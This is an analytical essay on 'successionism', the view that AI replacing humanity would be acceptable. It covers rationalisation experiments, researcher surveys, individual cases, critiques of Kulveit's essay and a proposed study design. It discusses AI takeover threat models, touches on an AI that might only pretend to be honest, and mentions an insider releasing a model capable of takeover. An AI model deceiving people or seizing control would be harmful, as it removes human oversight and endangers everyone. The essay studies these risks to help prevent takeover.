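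Palladium's 2023 essay *Make Yourself Human Again* calls people who both build AI and despair of it "doomer accelerationists". The typical one works at a big AI laboratory, thinks the work will probably kill everyone, and believes that speeding it up is the best or only response. Sometimes he expects faster progress to help people learn how to control AI, but at other times he admits that it won't, can't think of anything else to do, and hopes for the best.

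The essayist blames acceptance of AI replacement on a crisis in humanism, which treats human value and human agency as the foundation of all philosophy. If AI will eventually outdo people at everything, humanists seem to have two choices. They can fight off despair while trying to prevent this, or lose faith in humanity and embrace whatever comes next. On this account, despair about AI may cause a low opinion of humanity, whereas people who worry that doubt breeds complacency assume the low opinion comes first. Both may happen. The essayist also mentions a powerful executive at an AI company who was pessimistic about how humans organise society and hoped that AI would solve social problems. His low opinion of people may well have preceded his hopes for AI.

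Palladium's portrait is based on the essayist's conversations, so we can't tell from it how many such people there are. The essay warns that people use claims of inevitability to demoralise their opponents. But it also suggests that if the gods have a plan you can't affect, maybe it isn't your problem, and it advises readers to pursue their own ambitions. A despairing reader who followed this advice might feel better but would do no more to prevent a takeover.

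### Experiments on outcomes that seem likely

People tend to prefer what they expect. In the 1980 American presidential election, the correlation between expecting a candidate to win and preferring him was about 0.51. But a correlation can't show whether people expect what they want or come to want what they expect. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tried to find out by changing people's expectations.

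In the week before the November 2000 US presidential election, researchers surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall in Palo Alto and Stanford University. Each person received one of five versions of the survey, which attributed different forecasts to a group of experts. The forecasts ranged from Al Gore winning by 51% to 43% to George W. Bush winning by the same margin. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be on a nine-point scale. Republicans and Democrats both tended to rate a candidate higher when the survey gave him a better chance, even if he belonged to the other party, though Democrats' ratings of Bush rose only modestly. Independents and undecided voters showed no clear trend.

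These forecasts also told people which candidate was more popular, so some may just have followed the majority. To avoid this problem in the second experiment, Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford undergraduates that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in tuition fees over the next three years. Each student read about either an increase or a decrease, which was either very large or very small, and rated its desirability on a 15-point scale. Students rated a large change as more desirable when it seemed more likely, even if it was an increase. Likelihood made no difference to their ratings of small changes. Kay and colleagues concluded that people rationalise a likely outcome only when they care about it.

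Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, tested whether people rationalise an expected change more once it arrives. Three field studies, one of them preregistered, covered a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario and Donald Trump's presidency. In each case, people rationalised the change more in the days just after it took effect than in the days just before. If people respond to AI in the same way, their acceptance could rise just as AI systems gain control, when resistance might still matter.

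But people don't always accept what they expect to happen. *Reactance versus rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) reports two studies in which people who believed a restriction on their freedom was sure to take effect viewed it more favourably than a comparison group did, and valued the freedom they would lose less. When there was still a chance that the restriction wouldn't take effect, people responded in the opposite way. It is unclear how certain a restriction must seem before people rationalise it, since the Stanford students were already rationalising a large fee increase at a likelihood of 80%. Still, these results suggest that telling people AI takeover is inevitable may encourage them to accept it, while calling it likely but avoidable may encourage them to resist.

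Kay and Jost both work on system justification, the theory that people are motivated to defend the social system they live in, and other research in this tradition has had trouble with replication. FORRT's *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2026 attempt in Japan to repeat one of Kay's later studies. Neither of its two experiments found the predicted effects. Another entry, *Loving Those Who Justify Inequality*, lists two failed replications. These failures concern related effects, and Laurin's field studies broadly support the 2002 finding. But Laurin and Kay have worked together, so support from unconnected researchers would be more convincing.

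A fee increase or an unwelcome president is far less serious than human extinction. The people in these experiments expected to survive the outcome, and they could hope to reverse it at another election. None of the studies tested AI developers. The effects were limited, since students always preferred a fee decrease to an increase and partisans still strongly preferred their own candidate. The experiments therefore support the claim that expecting a loss can make it seem less bad to people who care about it. They don't show that people who dread an outcome will come to call it good, as a convert to successionism would have to.

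### What the origin of a belief can show

A developer who adopts successionism purely to feel better about working at an AI laboratory could still be right. Kulveit doesn't deny this, and he argues separately that successionism is false and dangerous. Her motive matters mainly because it makes her agreement weaker evidence. If developers would come to favour AI succession whether or not it was good, we can't learn whether it is good from how many of them favour it.

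Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that someone could write a very similar essay about belief in AI risk. He also thought it was bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments. He would have preferred three essays: first a neutral one on how systems of ideas spread, then a refutation of successionism, and finally an explanation of why successionism in particular spreads.

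Psychological explanations of the fear of AI are easy to find. According to one reader, the economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that the fear appeals to people partly because they feel they have secret and important knowledge. Another reader wondered whether they found it more comfortable to believe that doom was very likely, because further bad news would hardly hurt and they could keep trying without feeling that the fate of the universe depended on their being good enough. People who are paid to work on preventing takeover also have a financial reason to think the danger is large.

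Kulveit conceded much of this. He has similar concerns about how belief in doom spreads, and he agreed that he could have used several ideologies as examples. He chose a particular case because the abstract version confuses readers. He also said that explaining how almost any ideology spreads tends to weaken it. If so, readers who find successionism less appealing after his explanation should be careful about treating that as evidence against it, because a similar explanation might have weakened a true belief just as much.

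Another critic thought that most successionists reach their view at least partly by reasoning about ethics, consciousness and the long-term future. This critic feared that if their views could be explained almost entirely by the comfort they bring, the same kind of explanation would undermine nearly any belief. Kulveit replied that many ideas spread because they are useful, such as the rule that people should stop at red lights. He thinks the spread of successionism needs another explanation because it doesn't help anyone predict events or cooperate. He accepts that some of it comes from serious reasoning, but guesses that it is a small part. In his view, ethics and long-range forecasting are so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and they tend to pick one that fits what they already believe. He added that "close to zero philosophers" endorse the forms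 of successionism he discusses.

That last claim needs some qualification, since Shiller and Dietrich, both philosophers, have defended replacing humanity. They imagine happy or morally superior machines, so Kulveit could still be right about the versions of the idea popular in the AI industry. But ethics is just as hard for people who defend human control, and they can also find profound-sounding reasons for what they already believe.

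The commenter who wanted powerful AI to keep some intelligence in the solar system added that they don't work in AI and so lack the temptations Kulveit describes. They do lack the builder's temptation, but their argument might also console someone who dreads extinction, and that dread is one of Kulveit's five tensions. With five tensions to choose from, Kulveit can explain almost any individual successionist, so his account is hard to test on one person.

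Motivated reasoning is easier to test for in groups than in individuals. If *The Memetics of AI Successionism* is right, successionism should be more common among people close to AI development and become more common as AGI approaches. But finding more successionists at AI labs wouldn't be enough to show motivated reasoning, because people who already like the idea of AI successors may be more likely to take jobs there. Researchers would need to ask people for their views before they entered the industry and again several years later.

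### Tests for motivated reasoning

People can look for signs of motivated reasoning in their own views without waiting for such a study. Kulveit hopes that just knowing about the pressure will protect people a little, and he advises them to pause when a surprisingly elegant answer makes them feel enlightened or heroic.

One test for motivated reasoning is whether a person accepted AI replacement before taking a job in AI. Someone who argued for AI successors as a student and joined a laboratory years later didn't adopt the view to excuse the work, but someone who first found it convincing a month after accepting an offer should be more suspicious of their own reasoning. The test isn't conclusive, since new employees also hear new arguments, and it doesn't help with people who adopted the view out of despair.

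Asking what would change a person's mind also helps show whether their reasoning is motivated. Faggella, for example, should by his own criteria reject an AI that turned out to feel nothing. A successionist who would welcome any AI, whatever we learned about it, may hold the view because it is comforting. But some people hold a moral principle that no discovery about AI could refute, and they should at least be able to say what kind of argument would count against it.

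Another sign of motivated reasoning is failing to apply a premise when doing so would require a sacrifice. Someone who says humanity deserves replacement because of factory farming, but has never considered eating less meat, is probably using the animals as an excuse. A developer who says it doesn't matter who controls the future could ask herself whether she would be equally content for a rival company's AI to control it.

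People who feel resigned to AI takeover can imagine learning that it was preventable. If they would be relieved and want to help, they never thought replacement was good, and they should check how sure they are that nobody can stop takeover. *Overly convenient clusters*, a post that draws on Aesop's fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, describes how this check can go wrong. A person who notices that missing out on the grapes would hurt less if he could never have had them is tempted to conclude that he couldn't, when he might have reached them with a ladder.

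Safety researchers can similarly ask themselves how they would feel if they learned that the chance of an AI takeover was only one in ten thousand. Any who would feel more disappointed than relieved have a motive for believing in the danger, and they should recheck their reasons for thinking the risk is high.

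## What the evidence shows about doubt and resolve

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether losing confidence in humanity makes people do less to prevent AI takeover. Researchers have asked people how likely an AI catastrophe is, how threatened they feel and how bad human extinction would be, and journalists have interviewed people who would welcome being replaced by AI. Little of this evidence concerns doubt about human values, and even less of it measures what people do.

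### How common acceptance is

There seems to be no published survey that asks AI researchers whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. The best-known survey of the field, from 2023, asked 2,778 researchers several questions about probability. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), one question asked how likely they thought AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, but these estimates don't show whether they would dread or welcome that outcome. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, and specialists disagree about whether deliberately empowering a successor species would count as disempowerment.

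The answers also depend heavily on who is asked. The mean was 50.5% when the audience at a public Harvard event answered an adapted version of the question. People who attend a talk on AI risk are probably more worried than most, and the wording and date also differed. Answers to a survey about accepting replacement could easily vary as much, so a result from one audience wouldn't tell us much.

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers and concludes that most are not concerned. Their lack of concern could explain a lack of effort even if they have no doubts about humanity, because someone who expects AI to remain under control doesn't need to decide whether losing control would be acceptable.

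The public seems more worried. In a survey of Americans reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 47.9% agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction" and 72.4% agreed that AI safety is one of the most important issues in the world today. But 57.2% also agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI. The figures for extinction and control add up to more than 100%, so some people probably agreed with both, which suggests that many had not thought hard about either. None of these questions was about whether extinction would be acceptable, though people who were content with it would have little reason to rank AI safety so highly.

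There is even less evidence that acceptance is spreading. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says that ideas about letting AI succeed humanity have gradually gained momentum in recent years, citing a Vox article by Sigal Samuel. The article describes a subculture and a symposium, but it doesn't compare the number of successionists at two different dates. The paper also mentions Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion worshipping an AI godhead, but says that some of these movements may not have lasted long.

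David A. Price's 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay on "cheerful apocalyptics" is also journalism. Price was familiar with two camps, the optimists who thought alignment would be easy and the "doomers" who wanted a pause. He then came across people who asked why it would matter if AI wiped us out. His account of finding them, quoted on Slashdot, begins with a repost of Richard Sutton in his X feed. This is a sensible way to find people with an unusual opinion, but it can't show how many others share it.

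Jaron Lanier, one of Price's interviewees, thinks the people who believe humans should get out of AI's way are few but hold positions of great influence. Landymore points out in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that Sutton, the most distinguished of them, doesn't run a big technology company or design its models. The headline is also stronger than the interviews justify. Sutton spoke on the record, and said extinction would be OK if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be.

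### The "5–10%" of AI developers

People often say that 5–10% of AI developers would accept human extinction. For instance, a commenter on Scott Alexander's 2024 essay about AI successors asks why others aren't angry at "the 5-10% of people in AI development" who think it acceptable for AGI to supplant us, but gives no source for the figure.

The nearest thing to a source is Andrew Critch. His 2024 estimate of 1–10%, as mentioned earlier, was an impression from conversations with colleagues. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) attributes two further estimates to him:

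- About 5% of AI professionals think AI will be fitter for survival than humans, and that we should embrace this and go extinct as most species do.
- About 10% are comfortable with extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior and the universe to be better for the change.

The essay gives no sample or survey question for either number. If the two groups don't overlap, they total 15%, above the top of Critch's 2024 range. If the larger group includes all of the smaller one, the total is 10%.

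Critch's figures could be too high or too low. A researcher known for worrying about extinction will attract people who want to argue about it, and some of them may exaggerate for effect, but people who fear for their jobs may keep quiet. His figures are a good reason to conduct a survey, but they can't replace one.

The median of 5% from surveys of researchers may add to the confusion. In *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, AI Impacts, a research group that runs such surveys, warns that the figure means the researcher in the middle sees a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. It doesn't mean that 5% of researchers expect one, let alone that 5% would accept one.

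Even if Critch is right, acceptance of a takeover may not be the main obstacle to preventing one. One of his readers argued that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most economic and political power, so the reader expected the hard part to be getting them to agree that extinction was coming and on which policies would stop it. If so, raising people's opinion of humanity would do less good than showing them where AI development is heading. Critch's forecast gives some reason to doubt the reader's argument, since he expects the minority who tolerate a gradual takeover to gain power from it.

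### Whether doubt goes with acceptance

The most relevant experiments concern how bad people think extinction would be. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 2,507 people (members of the British and American public, and British students) to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Someone finds extinction uniquely bad if they think the step from 80% to 100% is worse than the step from no deaths to 80%. Philosophers who care about the long-run future usually think so, because the survivors of the 80% catastrophe could rebuild.

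Most participants did not think human extinction would be uniquely bad, although they did think it needs to be prevented. They were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad when an animal species died out, apparently because with humans they focused on the people who would die rather than on the future that would be lost.

This is mildly reassuring for anyone who worries that doubt breeds complacency. If people want to prevent extinction mainly because of the deaths it would cause, thinking less of humanity's long-run future removes a reason most of them weren't relying on. Doubt should weaken resolve more among people who care about AI risk chiefly for the sake of the far future, as many effective altruists do.

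But Schubert and colleagues also found that people tended to see extinction as uniquely bad when told that humanity would otherwise go on to a utopia. So beliefs about how well humans will do can affect how much people think is at stake, which is roughly the third step of the reasoning set out at the beginning. The experiment made the future look better, though, and making humans look worse might not have an equal and opposite effect. It also measured judgements rather than effort, and in its extinction scenario, nothing replaced humanity. People who think an empty world is a great loss might feel differently about a world full of AIs.

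Polls that ask whether people would trust an AI more than a politician don't measure whether they would accept an AI takeover. A voter who is sick of her government and would prefer an honest machine supports handover, at least in a mild form, but she wants better government for humans. That might even make her keener on alignment research, since a machine that only pretended to be honest would be worse than the politicians.

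There also appears to be no study linking misanthropy to acceptance of AI replacement. *Attitudes towards AI* examines how attitudes to the technology relate to personality traits such as Machiavellianism, psychopathy and narcissism. These traits describe how a person feels about and treats others, which doesn't establish what they think of humanity as a whole. For example, a gentle person can believe that humanity does more harm than good.

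Individual testimony does connect doubt with weaker resolve. A commenter under Alexander's essay wrote that if human life contains more suffering than pleasure, or if humans do more harm than good to animals and nature, we should consider making ourselves extinct. The commenter thinks these claims are mostly true and says this is the default view in much of their social circle. Another reader called these friends poseurs and replied that if they really believed this, they would have killed themselves. The commenter answered that whether to go on living is a separate question from whether humanity is good for the universe, just as someone can close a window against the cold and still oppose global warming. That answer is fair, but the same gap between opinion and conduct makes such statements a poor guide to resolve. People who say humanity should end may never act on it, and some may even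 vote for strict AI regulation.

### Cases on both sides

Michael Druggan, an engineer, is probably the clearest case of someone whose moral views weakened his will to prevent AI from replacing humans. He left Elon Musk's company xAI in July 2025. TechIssuesToday reports that the company fired him, but quotes nobody from xAI. Druggan said the separation resulted from posts about his "stance on AI philosophy". When another user on X wrote that they would prefer their child to live, he replied, "Selfish tbh". He reasoned that an AI might one day matter 10^100 times as much, morally, as a person, and that trying to prevent such an AI would then be very selfish, even if it endangered those he loved. He later said that he wasn't anti-human and didn't want extinction, though he still considered superintelligence worth the risk.

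Druggan's argument doesn't depend on doubt about human values. If an AI matters 10^100 times as much as a person, it outweighs eight billion people, however good or bad they are. Persuading him that humans are much kinder than he had thought wouldn't change his conclusion. To change it, a critic would have to show that no AI could matter that much, that the AI we are likely to get wouldn't, or that moral significance doesn't entitle anyone to other people's lives.

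The reader of Barnett's essay who moved from AI safety to animal welfare is a better example of doubt leading to less work on preventing takeover. But the reader compared the likely results of the two kinds of work, and may have been right. Teslo's laboratory employee seemed complacent but stated no doubt about humanity.

Other doubters want to prevent takeover. Alexander is unsure whether the future should be human, but he calls for alignment work and would like a worldwide pause. MacAskill expects people to waste most of the future's potential and still wants developers to keep AI under control. Christiano considered that some unaligned AIs might deserve to inherit the world, and spent years working on alignment anyway. These cases show that doubt doesn't always weaken resolve. We can't infer from them how often it does, because philosophers and researchers who publish careful essays about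 their doubts are unusual people. Someone who quietly lost interest in AI safety after reading a bleak book about factory farming wouldn't write an essay about it.

An essay in AI Frontiers inadvertently provides more evidence of this kind. It argues that total utilitarians at AI companies endanger humanity because they might sacrifice humans for a universe full of blissful machines. As evidence of their influence, it says effective altruists hold the main leadership positions in AI alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But if the essay is right about who leads alignment work, the same philosophy that makes some people open to AI successors has also led many to spend their careers trying to prevent a takeover.

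People who doubt human values may not be trying to prevent quite the same thing as everyone else. According to AI Frontiers, Oxford's now-closed Future of Humanity Institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", which threatens all intelligent life that originates on Earth, from "hx-risk", which threatens only humans. A future in which happy AIs replaced us would be a disaster only in the second sense. A person could therefore work very hard to stop a paperclip maximiser but make little effort to stop a likeable successor. Counting the hours people work on "AI risk" would not reveal this difference.

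Other employees have shown resolve in public. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". That September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and two colleagues who still worked there backed some of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Fortune, 2026). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

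If Marks is right, working close to AI development doesn't generally make people less worried, as Kulveit's account might suggest it would. But people can be worried and still make excuses for carrying on. Signing a letter is also much easier than resigning, and the signatories were self-selected. Most importantly, we can't tell from the letter or the posts what these people think of human values. They show that many people building AI are concerned about the danger, but to learn how doubt affects that concern, we would need to compare the builders who doubt human values with those who don't.

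Even a clear correlation between doubting human values and complacency about AI takeover would not show which causes the other. The experiments on rationalisation suggest that people who expect humans to be replaced, or who profit from building AI, might come to think less of humanity as a result. A third factor, such as depression, could also cause both. A depressed person may think badly of people and do little about anything, without the first causing the second.

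### Argue, ignore or stigmatise

AI Frontiers argues that institutions should treat utilitarianism itself as a danger. It calls the philosophy's influence on AI development a severe "insider threat" and suggests that the US government could block that influence once AI can automate more of its own research. It also argues that it is profoundly undemocratic for a worldview that most of the public rejects to guide such an important technology. It recommends a rival theory, Eigenism, in which people give more weight to the welfare of those they are closely connected with.

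The concern about democracy is that voters might decide to limit AI's power, and that utilitarian employees who consider this a terrible loss for future minds might then release an AI capable of taking over. This concern is reasonable, and an employee who did that would be extremely dangerous. But companies can guard against it by restricting who can copy or release a model. The same restrictions would stop a thief, a spy or an employee with a grudge, whereas screening employees for their moral views would catch only those who answered honestly.

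The essay also admits that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. It bases its prediction of what utilitarians would do on a paper by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom about "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that could get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. AI Frontiers describes a compromise in the paper that gives such minds 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%, and concludes that utilitarians forced to choose would almost certainly choose the AIs. Some would, but people who propose a compromise to avoid that choice have shown some reluctance to make it.

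Stigma also makes the problem harder to measure. AI Frontiers suggests that accelerationists in the industry may keep quiet because companies part with employees who speak openly, and gives Druggan as an example. It classes him as an accelerationist, although his argument from moral significance is much closer to the utilitarian reasoning it describes as more dangerous. If people hide their opinions, colleagues can't challenge those opinions, and nobody can tell how many people in a company share them.

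Some people favour shunning at a personal level. One of Alexander's readers said that hardly anyone would find it strange to cut ties with a person who wanted to replace all Chinese people with robots, and asked why it should be strange if the person wants to replace everybody. Another reader thought people rarely end friendships over abstract disagreements. The first reader's comparison is fair for someone who is trying to bring replacement about, but not for a friend who only wonders whether humans deserve the future. Much of the harm from stigma would come from treating the two alike.

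Richard Ngo worried that essays like Kulveit's, which explain the spread of successionism before refuting it, would escalate a memetic conflict between AI safety and accelerationism, in which each side spreads whatever ideas weaken the other. The comments on the essay gave his worry some support. One reader turned Kulveit's counter-arguments into slogans, such as "The AI you want isn't the AI you'll get", then remembered Ngo's point and felt bad about having manufactured ammunition. Another replied that surviving means winning, winning means fighting, and fighting takes good ammunition, and thought even hostile phrases about people who want to murder our children might have a place in public debate.

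A third reader warned that catchy phrases polarise people and preferred to rely on institutions that work. Nobody needs to advertise bread as free of anthrax, because people trust the boring institutions that keep food safe. The reader also thought slogan contests might favour successionists, since language models are better at producing words than at maintaining humane institutions. Others discussed stirring up group hatred of AI. One expected survival to require public anger at an outgroup, while another pointed out that an AI could learn the same chauvinism and turn it on humans.

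Ngo's concern seems right about methods. Slogans and contempt can be used against a true belief as easily as a false one, and a movement that relies on them gives thoughtful doubters a reason to leave. Escalation is also a risk if only one side is careful, but advocates of human survival have the more popular position and less need to risk a shouting match.

Ignoring successionism would avoid giving it publicity. The reader who wanted arguments to use conceded that the idea might remain so distasteful that this would work, but wouldn't count on it, since large podcasts already give it a platform. Silence would also leave people with honest doubts hearing only from those who want to push the doubts further. Arguing with the doubters seems better, because it can separate the claim that humans behave badly from the claim that AI would do better, and many doubters hold only the first. Companies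 can still discipline employees for what they do with a model, whatever those employees think about the future.

### How to test the causal claim

Researchers could first use a list experiment to estimate how many people would accept AI replacing humanity, without asking anyone to admit it. Half the participants see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a fifth, such as "It would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity". If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.0, about 10% accept the fifth.

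The method protects people's privacy but needs a very large sample. If individual counts have a standard deviation of about 1, a survey the size of the 2023 one, with 2,778 researchers split into two groups, would have a margin of error of about ±7 percentage points, too wide to distinguish 5% from 10%. Reducing the margin to 4 points would take nearly 10,000 people.

To test the effect of doubt, researchers would have to vary how much participants doubt human values. They could randomly assign participants to read one of four essays: one on human cruelty, one on how good an AI successor might be, one claiming that takeover is inevitable, and one on an unrelated subject. Comparing the first two would show whether a low opinion of humans has any effect without a high opinion of AI. Each participant would receive $100 to divide between research on preventing takeover and another charity.

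A fall in donations to the research wouldn't be enough to show complacency, since participants might simply have come to think that less was at stake. So before reading anything, participants would write down how much they would give if a takeover destroyed nearly all the future's value, half of it, or none. Afterwards they would say how much they now think it would destroy. The shortfall is the gift they had planned for that answer minus the gift they make. With invented figures, the study might come out in either of these ways:

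| Group | Planned gift, given their new beliefs | Actual gift | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated essay | $40 | $34 | $6 |
| Human cruelty, first possible result | $29 | $22 | $7 |
| Human cruelty, second possible result | $39 | $22 | $17 |

Donations fall by $12 in both cases. In the first, people have changed their minds about the stakes and act accordingly. In the second, their beliefs have barely changed but they have stopped acting on them, which is what critics of doubt fear. If shortfalls have a standard deviation of $25, researchers would need about 400 people per essay to have an 80% chance of detecting a $5 difference.

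Self-interest might still influence the beliefs themselves. To check, the researchers could tell half of each group before the reading that they may keep any money they don't give to the research. If the essay on cruelty lowers estimates of the stakes more in that half, self-interest is probably part of the reason.

Giving a few dollars takes much less commitment than choosing a career, so the researchers should also contact participants a year later and ask what they have done since. They should recruit AI developers as well as the public, because developers have more influence over whether AI takes over and stronger reasons to find a takeover acceptable.
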